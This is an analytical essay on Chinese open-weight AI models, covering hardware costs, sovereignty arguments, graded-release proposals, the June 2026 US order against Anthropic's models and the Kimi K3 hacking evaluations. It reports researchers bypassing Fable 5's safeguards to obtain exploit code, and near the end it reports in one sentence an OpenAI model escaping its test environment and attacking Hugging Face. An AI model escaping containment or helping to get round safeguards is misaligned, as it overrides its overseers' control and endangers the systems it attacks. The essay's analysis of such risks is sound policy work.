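| Median download from Hugging Face, 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 GB | 0.4 GB | None; an ordinary laptop is enough |

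These are minimum figures. The accelerators also need memory for the text they are processing, and the amount grows with the length of the documents and the number of users. V3's design reduces calculation but doesn't save much memory, because each word fragment may need different parameters.

A university with two accelerators can therefore store K3 but cannot run it properly. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, goes further, calling open weights useless without the much more expensive components around them. That is true of K3 in most poor countries, but not of the models in the bottom half of the table.

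### Small models and shared machines

Most users of open models run ones far smaller than K3. Hugging Face reports that models with a few hundred million parameters already handle search and document processing, while those with a few billion write code and solve reasoning problems. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked 15 notable open-model releases between mid-June and mid-July, ranging from 556 million to 952 billion parameters. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one on its answers, as DeepSeek did with R1.

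A small model in the right language may be enough for many of the needs that Fang and colleagues mention, such as advice for farmers or teaching materials. Language is less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least judging by the number of languages models are said to support. Wang and Siler-Evans list 119 for Qwen3 and 102 for R1, but they know of no standard measure of how well models handle each one.

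This reply supports a more modest claim about access, that free weights let poor countries run useful models, though weaker ones than rich countries can run. It also weakens the case for publishing every model on their behalf, because the models they can most easily run are generally the least capable of dangerous work. A developer could keep a dangerous large model private and still publish small models distilled from it, provided those were not dangerous too.

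The better argument for releasing large models is that not every user needs to own the hardware to run them. Suppose a clinic sends a model 10 million tokens of notes and questions a month and receives 2 million in reply. At the prices that Wang and Siler-Evans collected in July 2025, this would cost $9.88 with R1 on DeepSeek's service and $36 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek could have set its low price without releasing the weights. But because R1's weights are public, any other company can host the model and charge less, and a clinic that does not want to send its records to China can choose a host elsewhere.

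A clinic that rents access to a hosted model loses some of the benefits of open weights. It needs a reliable connection, must send its records off-site, and loses the service if it cannot pay. Licences may also limit competition. Sharma notes that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

A regional centre like the one Fang and colleagues propose would avoid some of these problems. If a group of universities or ministries shared 18 or 35 accelerators, the cost to each might be manageable, and the records could stay in the region. Such a centre could host K3 only because Moonshot AI released the weights. The claim that large open models give poor countries access therefore depends heavily on centres like this, but Fang and colleagues do not name one that already runs a large model.

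### An assessment from India

Kotasthane and colleagues work at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, and write from the perspective of a country that uses more AI than it makes. They see an immediate benefit in lower costs. Citing Nikkei Asia, they report that Indian companies are switching to Chinese models to contain their costs, and that one investor says start-ups have cut theirs by "an order of magnitude".

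Kotasthane and colleagues also include the revenue that ModelScope's flywheel leaves out. In their version, free models attract developers, developers rent cloud computing to run what they build, and the rent funds the next model. This works much better for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, than for a company that only makes models. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the quarter to September 2025, and they attribute much of that growth to people building on Qwen. Developers in a country with few data centres may therefore download a model for free but regularly pay a foreign company to run it.

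It is less clear whether that amounts to dependence. Sharma compares open models with the telecoms networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Sharma acknowledges that model weights are different because the supplier cannot take them back. But the country still depends on the supplier for the next model, and for whatever chips and cloud services the country has built around the current one.

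Kotasthane and colleagues think this dependence is still shallow. They do not count Qwen's derivatives as lock-in, because a customer is locked in only when rewriting software and retraining models costs more than staying. Sharma observes that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese bases. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to do the same, and to build up its own applications, industrial data and fine-tuning skills. India's large software industry can follow this advice, but a country without one may have to take whatever bundle of model, chips and cloud services it can buy on credit.

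They expect China to begin restricting its most capable models around late 2028, once a few large companies dominate its market and foreign customers find it hard to leave. China might delay releases, require licences for the largest models, or offer better terms to members of Chinese-led bodies such as the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Small models would probably remain free, so poor countries would keep the models they can run themselves. But they would lose the large ones they hoped to share, unless developers elsewhere published replacements. Draft export rules appeared in October 2026, about two years earlier than forecast.

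## Sovereignty and graded release: the legal debate of spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, some months before those draft rules, Chinese legal scholars were debating whether China needs open weights to be independent in AI, and whether some models are too dangerous, or too valuable, to publish. A scholar could answer yes to both. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defended open weights on grounds of sovereignty in *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, written with Xu Lei and published in June, but he has also argued for graded rules.

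In May, the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe two speakers' remarks in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights a matter of sovereignty but worried that nobody could recall them once they were released. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control.

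### Three dangers and three arrangements

Zhang and Xu argue that a country whose ministries and banks rely on a foreign closed model faces three dangers: every question sends data to the company's servers abroad, nobody in the country can examine the model, and the company can cut off service at any time. A closed model from a domestic company removes the first two dangers, but only users who hold the weights themselves avoid all three.

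| Danger | Foreign closed model | Domestic closed model | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leave the country | Yes | No | No |
| No oversight of the model | Yes | No | No |
| The provider can cut users off | Yes | Yes | No |

Cheung and Wang explain that the last column appeals to the Chinese state because government offices, financial institutions and the military can run a downloaded model entirely offline, so they can test it and fine-tune it on classified data.

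The table simplifies the facts, especially on oversight. A Chinese regulator can demand answers from a Chinese company, but a bank that uses the company's closed model still sees only the model's replies. A bank that holds the weights can test the model as much as it likes, but it usually cannot find out which data the developer trained it on. China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026) reports an example from John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance and spoke at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Higgins said a friend who chairs a bank was very worried about using open models at the bank, because it was sometimes impossible to tell where they came from.

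The danger of being cut off also depends on the user. A domestic company may go bankrupt, raise its prices or withdraw an old version that a hospital depends on. The hospital can do little about this, but the Chinese government could probably order the company to continue the service. A domestic closed model is therefore safer for the government than the table suggests.

### Holding weights and publishing them

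The larger gap in the argument is that it shows why a ministry should want the weights, but not why everyone else should have them. A Chinese developer could give the ministry a copy under a confidential contract, and the ministry could run it offline for as long as it wished. The ministry would avoid all three dangers without criminals getting a copy.

Publication matters more to users who could not get such a contract, like a small hospital or a foreign government. A foreign government has a particular reason to prefer a published model, because Beijing could stop a Chinese company from honouring a private contract. The sovereignty argument therefore gives other countries a better reason to want Chinese models published than it gives China to publish them.

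Zhang and Xu give two further reasons that do concern publication. One is the spread of technology. They hope that an "intellectual spillover" (智力溢出) from open models will offset the American restrictions on computing power and help Chinese chips catch up. Cheung and Wang cite remarks to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put China's computing power at 5 per cent of America's and said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. When developers around the world improve a Chinese model on their own machines, China benefits from their computing power. Open weights also let chipmakers adapt their products to a model, though a developer could give them the weights privately.

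Their other reason is a gap in American law. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Zhang and Xu conclude that Chinese models on sites such as Hugging Face can spread around the world and that American regulators will find this hard to stop. They are right about export law, but by July, Cheung and Wang note, the discussion in Washington had moved to banning open-weight models by country of origin. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from building on these models, though existing copies would remain.

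Gu Lingyun described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A state can close a bridge or shut down a power station, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Gu raised this worry at the same roundtable, according to Cheung and Wang. Users are protected because nobody can take the model away from them, but this also troubles the regulator. China cannot give other countries this protection and also keep the power to correct a mistake.

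### The American order of June 2026

In June, a US government order showed the danger of being cut off from American models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were.

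Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

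The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

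Washington's order supports the most questionable cell in the table. Fable 5 was a domestic closed model for American companies, and they lost access along with everyone else. The order named only foreigners, so a government can cut off its own companies without intending to.

The interruption is weaker evidence for choosing open weights, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. A company that had chosen an open model to guard against such an order would probably have been using a less capable model all year. Some users will still accept that tradeoff. A hospital or an army, for example, may care more about never losing its model than about having the best one.

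Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the loss of trust will outlast the order. They point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But training and testing a large model takes longer than a few days, so the order can explain at most when these models were released and how they were advertised.

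The same episode also supports Gu's worry. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and applied it to every user of Fable 5. Whether or not the government's order was justified, neither it nor the filter would have affected copies of the model if the weights had been public.

### Standards that come with a model

Zhang and Xu expect open models to bring China influence as well as independence. They write, in Cheung and Wang's translation, that countries using such models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this method "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and consider it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

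Companies that adopt a model could easily end up adopting its technical standards too. If an Indonesian company writes its software around Qwen's way of calling other programs, and perhaps buys chips that run Qwen well, the next Qwen will be the easiest model to install, and switching to a competitor's model will cost money.

Governance norms are less likely to spread with the models. Running Qwen doesn't require a government to adopt China's system for registering AI services, or to share China's view of what a model should refuse to discuss. The refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them with further training. Singapore, which built a recent national model on Qwen, remains free to write its own AI law.

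Other Chinese scholars give sovereignty a wider meaning. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, study "sovereign AI" in developing countries, with Brazil and Indonesia as their cases. They count a say in international rules as part of sovereign AI, and want these countries to prevent anyone from monopolising technical standards and governance rules. They recommend that China help by combining open models with local deployment.

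The two articles recommend much the same policy but describe its effect on other countries differently, and the influence that Zhang and Xu expect China to gain would weaken the promise of sovereignty. If countries that adopt Chinese models accept Chinese rules because changing would be too expensive, they control the model file but lose some control over their own rules. If they can easily refuse the rules, they keep their sovereignty, but China gains less influence.

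A country could accept this bargain knowingly, since adopting China's technical standards may be cheaper than inventing its own, just as it is cheaper to adopt another country's railway gauge. But a government choosing a model should know that one aim is to spread rules, particularly when Chinese officials present the model as a gift. *中国开源人工智能大模型对弥合全球数字鸿沟的贡献及风险应对* (2026), an article in a Xihua University journal, is more open about the risks. It credits Chinese open models with narrowing the digital divide, but warns of conflicts over data sovereignty and of states using governance as an instrument of power. It suggests aligning national and international rules only partly.

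### Chen Bing's tiers and Huang Li's list

Besides Zhang Huibin, supporters of limits include Zhou Hui, who led the work on the Model Law, and Zhang Linghan of the Scholars' Draft, both of whom have argued for graded regulation. Two of the 2026 proposals are specific enough to compare.

Chen Bing proposes grading technology by its importance. The developer of a basic, general-purpose model would file it with the authorities and then publish it. Strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay private, though its developer might share it within a strictly controlled group.

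Huang Li, whose research is part of a project financed by the National Social Science Fund, sorts models by what someone could do with them. Huang wants the government to draw up a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. A model would go on the list if its weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

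| | Chen Bing's three tiers | Huang Li's negative list |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How strategic the technology is, and whether it bears on national security | Possible use in making biological or chemical weapons, or in finding system weaknesses |
| Who decides | The authorities that handle filing, security assessment and export control | The government, which draws up the list |
| What happens to the model | Filing and release; assessment and export control; or little or no release | A ban on publishing the weights |

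As Cheung and Wang present them, neither proposal names the body that would test a model or sets a score at which a limit begins. Neither had legal force, and the draft export rules, Announcement No. 48, did not come until October.

Chen's middle tier would be difficult to apply to models on public download sites. Export controls normally let a company sell a product at home while restricting sales abroad. This works for machines, but anyone in the world can download a model from a public site. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans even on its own service, where users have accounts. Doing so would be harder still on a download site, which also could not stop a Chinese user from sending the file abroad. In practice, officials would have to either approve a model for release to the whole world or keep it off public sites.

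Sharing a model within a controlled group is more workable, but it becomes riskier as the group grows. In a hypothetical group of 50 institutes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). A controlled release therefore needs few recipients or very good security.

### One model under both proposals

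A hypothetical company in Chengdu has trained a 30-billion-parameter model to help programmers find and repair flaws. On a test with 100 hidden flaws in real software, it finds 60, compared with 55 for the best model that people can already download and 85 for the best closed model. The model provides no more information about chemistry or biology than an ordinary textbook.

Under Chen's scheme, officials would probably treat the model as a general programming tool, since it is small and well behind the leading closed model. The company would file it and publish the weights. A cautious official might call the search for software flaws a strategic technology and ask for an assessment, but the model would hardly count as core national-security technology.

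Huang's list would prohibit publishing the weights because people could use them to find weaknesses in computer systems. The description of the list makes no exception for small models or for models intended to repair the weaknesses they find.

So one proposal would probably let the company publish and the other would forbid it. Neither uses the most important figure, the 55 flaws that an available model already finds. A criminal who downloads the new model instead would find five more. Whether those five justify a delay depends on what they are and whether defenders will find them first.

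The results would be reversed if the company instead made a world-leading model for designing computer chips, with no unusual skill in hacking or weapons. Chen's scheme would require a security assessment and export controls because the model is strategic, but Huang's list would not cover it. Although both scholars would call their purpose anquan, Chen's tiers are meant to protect China's technological advantage as well as the public, while Huang's list is meant only to prevent harm.

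Taken literally, Huang's list would also be far too broad. Any good programming model can find some weaknesses, so the list would prohibit publishing most such models, including many that people already have. When Anthropic repeated the demonstration from the Amazon report, every model it tested could produce the same code for exploiting the flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

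Huang presumably has more serious abilities in mind, and a threshold could separate them from lesser ones. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a jailbreak scoring method that could be partly adapted for this purpose. Anthropic proposes to measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with. A regulator could apply both measures to the weights themselves, with the refusals removed. The imagined model would score low on the first, so officials could approve it without abandoning the list.

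### Who would measure the danger

A company knows its model best and has it before anyone else, but it usually also wants to release it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the internet regulator's security assessment and filing by the end of 2025. But this system covers services offered to the public, and its assessments concentrate on political content, so a model could pass without anyone checking what information it can provide about pathogens. CAICT has relevant experience from testing 15 coding models, but it tested them after their developers had released them and with their refusals in place.

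At Wuzhen, Higgins proposed shared tests and an internationally recognised certification system, according to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026). This would help the worried bank chairman, who could look for a certificate. It would work less well for Huang's list, because examiners testing whether a model can help make a weapon need to know which information is dangerous, and governments are reluctant to share that with each other. An international body might therefore test ordinary reliability while each country keeps its weapons tests to itself.

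On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, which its announcement calls the first such set of rules from any country's highest court. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) explains that if someone provides open-source code modules for AI free of charge and discloses their functions and security risks, courts may excuse the provider when another person uses the modules to infringe someone's rights. The court's officials reason that such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over later users. Because the protection depends on disclosing risks, it gives some developers a reason to examine their own work.

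The exemption in the Scholars' Draft had no such condition. Requiring disclosure is an improvement, because a developer must look for risks before it can disclose them. But the opinions refer to open-source software and code modules, so a court would still have to decide whether model weights qualify. They also deal with liability after harm has occurred, so a developer could disclose that its model helps people make a chemical weapon and publish it anyway, unless another rule prohibited this.

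### What fine-tuning does to a grade

Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, told the Wuzhen conference that sorting models into grades was a flawed approach. According to China Youth Daily, his reason was that developers may be underestimating what today's models can do, and that in a few years better methods of further training may unlock unnoticed abilities. Officials would then have released a model under a grade that no longer fits, and they could not get it back.

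A grade given at release stays correct only as long as later improvements don't push the model's score up to the limit. Suppose officials allow publication of any model that finds fewer than 70 of the 100 flaws. The imagined model finds 60, so it passes. A year later, someone fine-tunes it with a new method and it finds 75.

Officials could leave a margin: if they expected a gain of 15, they would approve only models that score below 55. The imagined model would then fail, and so would the one people can already download, which finds exactly 55. Testers can estimate part of the gain by fine-tuning the model before release, but they cannot test methods invented later, and more of these will appear the longer the model remains in use.

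Liu concludes that grading can hardly solve the problem at its root, and that society should look beyond the model to laws and industry standards. This doesn't follow from Liu's argument. If officials tend to underestimate models, they should leave a wider margin or wait longer. Publishing everything would expose the public to the same hidden abilities without any check. A graded system is also a law, so it is odd to recommend laws as the alternative. Liu's employer has published more than 460 models and would have much to lose from strict grades, but the technical point is sound, and anyone who designs a graded system will have to deal with it.

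Feng Wen, chief architect at MiniMax, also spoke at Wuzhen and explained why regulators cannot simply discourage fine-tuning. He said that companies and some countries train open models further on their own data to create their own "sovereign models", according to Zhejiang Daily's *三问AI开放共生* (2026). This gives users the independence that Zhang and Xu want for them. It also means that the model a country uses differs from the one Chinese officials assessed, and its new owner has no duty to send it back for another test.

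China could require its own companies to file again when they publish an altered model, but it cannot require this of foreign developers, who are free to alter any copy. A more promising approach is to limit what the model can do before releasing it. DeepSeek researcher Gao Xi said at the conference that the company is studying ways to do this, but the work is unfinished. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to find and supply that material, whereas removing a refusal only requires undoing the training that produced it. An attacker with expert knowledge might still be able to supply the missing material.

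A developer can also offer a new model through an API for six months and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. This delay is the better choice when test results are uncertain, because officials can end a delay that proves mistaken but cannot undo a release. It would fit well in Chen's middle tier.

### Limits in one country

Suppose China withholds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and a developer in another country publishes an equally good one eight months later. The Chinese limit has delayed access to such a model by eight months, which helps if software companies use the time to fix their products. If an equally good model is already available, the limit delays nothing, and the Chinese developer loses users to a competitor.

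Washington's order came close to this second case. According to Anthropic, the skill that alarmed the government was available from weaker models, including a Chinese one. Suspending Fable 5 therefore did little to restrict access to that skill, but it made the model's other abilities unavailable.

Limits on open release have the most effect in the country whose open models lead, and China is close to that position. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. That share does not measure how dangerous the models are, but if Chinese developers held back their best weights, people would have fewer strong models to download, at least for a while.

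The usual objection to limits on open models is that other countries would take over the market. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes this argument for the United States, warning that rules penalising open-weight systems would give up global leadership in open models to other countries. Chinese companies can say the same about Chen's and Huang's proposals. Developers in each country can then cite competition from the other to argue against any limits, even if both governments would prefer that nobody published the most dangerous models. A common threshold for those few models would remove that argument without requiring either country to restrict the rest.

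A senior engineer at Z.AI gave Cheung and Wang a different reason for not worrying. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has stronger models. That may be true of a conflict between the two countries, but it hardly applies to a criminal gang that rents a few machines to attack a hospital elsewhere. Nor does it apply to smaller models with a dangerous speciality, which cost much less to run. Huang's list would cover models of that kind regardless of size.

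Chen's highest tier would also affect countries that already depend on China for new versions of their models. If China classified a successor as core technology, those countries would not get it, and the model they have would gradually fall behind. Holding the old model's weights does not remove this danger, which is not among the three that Zhang and Xu describe.

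## Kimi K3 and the case for continued release, July to September 2026

Graded release was still only a proposal when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, on 16 July 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule according to Cheung and Wang. Between those dates, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and guard against loss of control. For the rest of the summer, Chinese companies kept publishing strong models while officials discussed whether to stop some releases.

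### What K3 can do

Within a day of its launch, K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 in a widely watched ranking of AI models for front-end web programming. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) calls this a first for a Chinese model. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026) points out that Moonshot acknowledged K3 still trailed the leading American models overall.

K3's hacking ability matters more for a decision about release. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

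One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

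The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is more serious than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22). But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

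K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they compared the models' full hacking abilities. The gap between K3 and the public versions of the American models, which have those safeguards on, is smaller and may even be reversed, because K3's users get its full hacking ability.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar findings. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks. K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. But when the testers had it research new vulnerabilities, it did not reach a confirmed security impact.

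### Both halves of Xi's speech

*Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) reports that Xi's first observation was about encouraging open source, openness, collaboration and sharing, and his second was about keeping AI secure, controllable and always under human control. Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

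Webster disputes some commentators' reading of the first observation, that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. Webster concludes that the government wants both open models and control but has not decided how to balance them. Alex He observes that neither the speech nor the founding announcement of the new AI organisation explicitly commits China to open-source models. Xi can praise open source and encourage companies to publish models without guaranteeing that they will always be allowed to.

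It is less clear what Xi meant by loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at a German institute, calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may point to concern about faults in the models themselves. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement. Arcesati therefore doubts that Chinese leaders necessarily share Western safety researchers' worries about models that pursue unintended goals.

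Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same forum, expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. That would be consistent with both observations, because a government can encourage open source in general and still forbid the release of a particular model.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

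On 16 July, the day K3 appeared, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia among the reported members, but no major Western democracy. According to He, ten of the signatories are African.

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and centres for AI cooperation with regional bodies including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 36 for each member other than China if non-members received none. Alex He expects China also to pay for much of the organisation's technical assistance and infrastructure, which could matter more than training to a country that lacks the machines to run a large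 model.

Cheung and Wang compare the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend for development. In their view, the organisation's main offer is access to models, which China has already delivered. But a country can download K3 without joining, so membership adds only the training, the centres and any help with infrastructure. China could provide all of these and still stop publishing the weights of its best models.

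The offer matches what many governments say they want. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the signing. Graylin and colleagues report that governments, in their submissions, prioritized building up their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

### Is K3 a public good?

Chinese scholars and officials often call open models public goods. In August, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua security centre CISS asked two guests how far this was true of models like K3. The guests were Chen Tianhao, who teaches public policy and law at Tsinghua, and Li Xiaojian, founder of the company Fangcun Leap. According to the published running order, the question took up less than a minute and a half of a discussion that ran for more than 37 minutes. Much more time went to how developers test models and how to keep AI agents safe while they are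 running.

K3's weights are close to a public good, but the machines that run K3 are not, because capacity used by one customer is unavailable to another. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies add capacity, but someone still has to pay for it.

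In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report that a Fudan University team prepared for the conference, Yao (2026) counts open-source models among the international public goods that China provides. Yao accepts that models alone are not enough and argues that richer countries should help poorer ones build computing infrastructure, skills, local-language models and tools for evaluating safety. These tools would be especially useful for open models, because a ministry that runs its own copy has no provider checking the model's answers.

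Yao also warns against creating new forms of technological dependence, but one of the report's examples shows how hard this is to avoid. The report presents Malaysia as the first Southeast Asian country with a complete sovereign AI system, in which a Malaysian company runs DeepSeek's models. The system still depends on China for its chips. It appears to be the project whose announcement the Malaysian government withdrew within a day in 2025.

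Yao calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" and recommends clear red lines. According to the report, governments have recently paid more attention to development and less to security. Red lines for open models would require testing each model before its release, and no body in China has clear authority to do this.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the closest candidate. Its director, Zhou Bowen, told the conference how evaluators could test models and agents, including their use of tools, throughout development. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But it also makes its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. Zhou and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, spoke at a safety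 forum that Concordia AI organised during the conference, where the subjects included open weights.

### Why companies and officials kept going

On 30 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", Gabriel Wagner's analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The title's claim is true of Moonshot and Z.AI, but not of every Chinese company. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, but it resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

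The companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. Cheung and Wang cite an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company. Customers who distrust a Chinese company's servers can still run its model on their own. Publishing also helps start-ups attract investors and staff, and Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for start-ups to serve every user themselves.

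These reasons explain why companies want to publish, but not why the government lets them. Webster assumes that Beijing could have stopped K3's release, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He offers several hypotheses about their thinking, based partly on conversations with Chinese experts. Even if officials do hold these beliefs, they could be mistaken.

### Few attackers can run the largest models

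Webster cites the cost of hardware mainly to explain why officials do not expect open models to help dissidents, who would also face identity checks and surveillance online. This argument is convincing when applied to political control inside China.

The argument is much less convincing for cyberattacks. Running K3 at full capacity for thousands of customers can cost millions of dollars, but an attacker needs only one copy for a few days. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights fit on 18 large accelerators. Renting these would cost $864 a day at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3. K3 would need more memory than the weights take up, and rental prices may have risen, but a gang hoping for a large ransom could afford even three times that amount.

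The skill needed to hack with these models is a better reason for reassurance. Webster notes that experienced security researchers with a great deal of computing power were directing Anthropic's Mythos when it found serious flaws in widely used software. An amateur with the same model might have found far less. It is uncertain how long skill will matter this much, since K3 completed the simulated network attack once without human direction. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported in June that security researchers thought GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper and easier.

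The hardware argument also conflicts with the claim that open weights give poor countries access to AI. Two days after Moonshot published the weights, a Xinhua article carried by Guangming Online as *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented K3 and similar models as affordable tools for less developed nations. But if K3 is too expensive for a criminal gang to run, it is also too expensive for most rural clinics, and any shared centres or cheap hosting companies that make it affordable for clinics may also rent it to criminals.

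The cost may even exclude the wrong people, because a health service needs enough machines to answer thousands of nurses every day, while a gang needs them only until an attack succeeds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sees little danger in giving weights to competitors, according to He, because running a large model well is difficult and running it cheaply is harder still. This difficulty and expense protect DeepSeek's business but are a serious obstacle for a poor country.

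A regional centre could separate the two groups by checking who its users are, but Moonshot could have supplied the weights to such centres privately instead of publishing them.

### American models may meet the dangers first

Webster puts the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind the leading American ones, citing the consensus in Silicon Valley. Several Chinese experts told him that if AI systems develop unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or require specific safeguards.

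An OpenAI model escaped from its test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, which supported this expectation. Chinese officials learned that a model could do this from an American accident.

How long officials have to act on such a warning depends on how far the Chinese model lags behind the American one and how soon the danger appears. If the lag is six months and the danger takes four months to appear, they have two months. If the danger takes seven months, the Chinese weights are already public by then.

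The lag also varies between skills. In August, Z.AI said its new model, GLM-5.3, had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But it was well behind in general knowledge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 42.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, which was lower than older Grok and Claude models. A model that trails in most respects can therefore be among the first to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability, in which case there would have been no earlier American model with that ability to serve as a warning.

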